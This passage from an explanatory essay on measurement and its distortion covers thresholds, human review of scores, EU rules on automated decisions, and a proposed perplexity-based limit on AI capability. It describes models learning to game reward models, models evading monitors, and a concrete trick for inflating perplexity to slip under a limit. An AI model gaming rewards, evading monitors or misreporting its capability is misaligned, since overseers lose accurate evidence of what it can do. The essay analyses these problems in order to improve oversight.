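Setting a threshold is another way to reduce the pressure. A hospital gains nothing by dealing with a patient faster than the four-hour limit requires. But thresholds encourage people to manipulate cases close to the cutoff, as the $49 thefts and the crack cases just above 280 grams show.

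Developers of AI systems can also stop training early. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that a language model cannot be trained for long on a reward model before it learns to game the reward. To know when to stop, developers need evidence of quality that the training has not used. A company whose rivals keep training has a commercial reason to continue.

### A person who can depart from the measure

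Letting officials set a score aside addresses loss by reduction, because they can consider what the score omits. But it does not reliably improve decisions. In the earlier example of a rule that makes 10,000 errors in 100,000 cases, officials who correct half of the errors do better than the rule only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about 5.6 per cent of its correct answers.

Police custody officers in Durham, in north-east England, chose which suspects could avoid court by joining a programme called Checkpoint, and they tended to be cautious. The Law Gazette reported in 2019 that the force had commissioned a risk tool, trained on 104,000 past custody events, to help them. A Law Society inquiry that examined such tools still concluded that people must always manage complex algorithms.

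An official reviewing a score can limit the distortion only with time to read the file, information the score lacks, and permission to disagree without a penalty. Robodebt's staff reportedly lacked that permission. The doctors in the health programme had some discretion but corrected little or none of the bias.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a solely automated decision as one made without meaningful human involvement. A clerk who approves every result without looking at it would not provide that involvement.

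The GDPR right against automated decisions has wide exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. People covered by the contract or consent exceptions can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The GDPR also does not cover police work against crime, but a separate EU directive has a similar rule for it.

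The word "solely" could exempt decisions in which a person merely confirms a score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Rijo attributes an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, introduced a narrower ban in February 2025. Nobody may use an AI system to make predictions about whether a person will commit a crime if those predictions are based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The Act's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car. A system may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests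 on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

The ban would stop a police force from labelling a man a likely burglar because of his address and debts. Software that forecasts where burglaries will happen generally falls outside the ban, because it does not assess individuals. Authorities have been able to impose fines for breaches only since August 2025, and each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The ban's effect on police practice is therefore hard to judge so far.

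Both laws are also vulnerable to the problem they address. If regulators check only whether a person took part, an agency can comply by hiring someone to approve results without reviewing them. Regulators would learn more by asking how often that person changes a result, and why, although a fixed quota of changes would create another target.

The rules may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to reduce the cost of complying with the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their position on the data part in October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*). In late November, the Commission was still working on the changes with the other EU institutions (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Michael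 McGrath, the commissioner responsible, denied that simpler rules would mean weaker protection.

### Declining to measure

An employer who pays a fixed wage and measures nothing avoids the loss caused by optimising for a measure, because people have no figure to improve. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder illustrates, this is best when the unmeasured work is essential and easy to neglect.

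Dropping a measure makes bad judgement harder to see. Without waiting-time figures, an English hospital might have left patients in a corridor for nine hours and had no record of it. Researchers had to collect data to discover judges' bad habits, such as harsher sentences after a football defeat. An agency can often collect figures without rewarding anyone for them, and Campbell trusted the Chicago census more than the vote for this reason. Keeping figures separate from rewards is difficult, since a newspaper can turn any published figure into a ranking.

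### A limit on AI capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on AI development that would depend largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text in tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

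A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower figures mean better predictions. Developers usually measure log-perplexity after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and also call it pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that better prediction drives most advances in AI, and published the company's own figures. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for shared limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people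 AI can get*, reported that they described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity is worth tracking. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many tests of AI have become obsolete. It can also reveal a change in pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

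Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data but objected that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

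| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. This loss by reduction would probably grow under a real limit, because companies would put more effort into the training that the limit ignores. Kaplan considers that training riskier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

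Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Across 19 models that anyone can download, he found that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year among the best models. If the same holds for leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, partly because the companies that trained these models were not under a limit. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile.

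Kaplan's other objection is that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse with almost no drawback. For example, the developer of a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 could train it to lower the probability it gives one common symbol, which makes up 1 per cent of the text, from a half to one in a million. Log-perplexity would rise to about 0.83, although the model would predict everything else as well as before. The developer could then train the model to predict the symbol again in later training, which the limit does not cover.

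Companies' figures can mislead even if nobody cheats. If one model splits a text into 100 tokens and another splits it into 120, the same total loss of 90 comes to 0.90 per token for the first and 0.75 for the second. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warned that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve most of the problem. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it, but he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes similar criticisms but still wants every leading company to publish its figures.

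An auditor could test each model on new text that its developer had not seen and check which tokens account for the loss, which would quickly expose the trick with the symbol. Testing models after all their training would come closer to measuring the construct. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

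These measures raise the weighting problem again, because a model might be weak overall but very good at evading monitors. Stopping development when any one measure crosses its limit would avoid adding them up, but people would still have to choose each limit. Perplexity could be one of the measures, because a very low figure is good evidence that a model is capable, though a high figure is poor evidence that it is safe.

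### Oversight by inquiry

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco doubt that better tests can solve the problem. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, August 2026), they argue that the competition that shapes AI models also shapes the tests meant to check the industry. A teacher has to work out what an exam rewards before changing the lessons, and may not bother, but an AI system trained with a test as its reward adapts without anyone having to understand the test. The three researchers want oversight to rely on learning and inquiry instead.

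The claim that nothing intervenes between a test and a model's adaptation to it is too strong, because developers decide which tests to train on. Google, for example, chooses not to penalise its models' written reasoning. But the argument applies well to any test that a developer uses during training or repeatedly consults when choosing between versions of a model.

The reporter who exposed the $49 thefts in Washington checked crime figures against insurance payments, which the officers had not prepared for. An inspector at an AI company could make a similar inquiry by picking a week of an agent's work, reading what it did, and following up whatever looked odd. This addresses both losses, because the inspector can notice something no test includes and the company cannot know in advance which work to make look good.

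Relying on inspectors' judgement is slower than relying on tests, and two inspectors may disagree about the same model. Courts adopted measures partly to escape this kind of inconsistency. A company also cannot plan for a standard that nobody has written down, and an inspector who depends on the company's goodwill for access may stop asking awkward questions. A sensible arrangement would use tests to decide where to look first and let inspectors go beyond them. An inspector who found that a model gave a common symbol almost no probability could ask the company why, even if no rule mentioned it.
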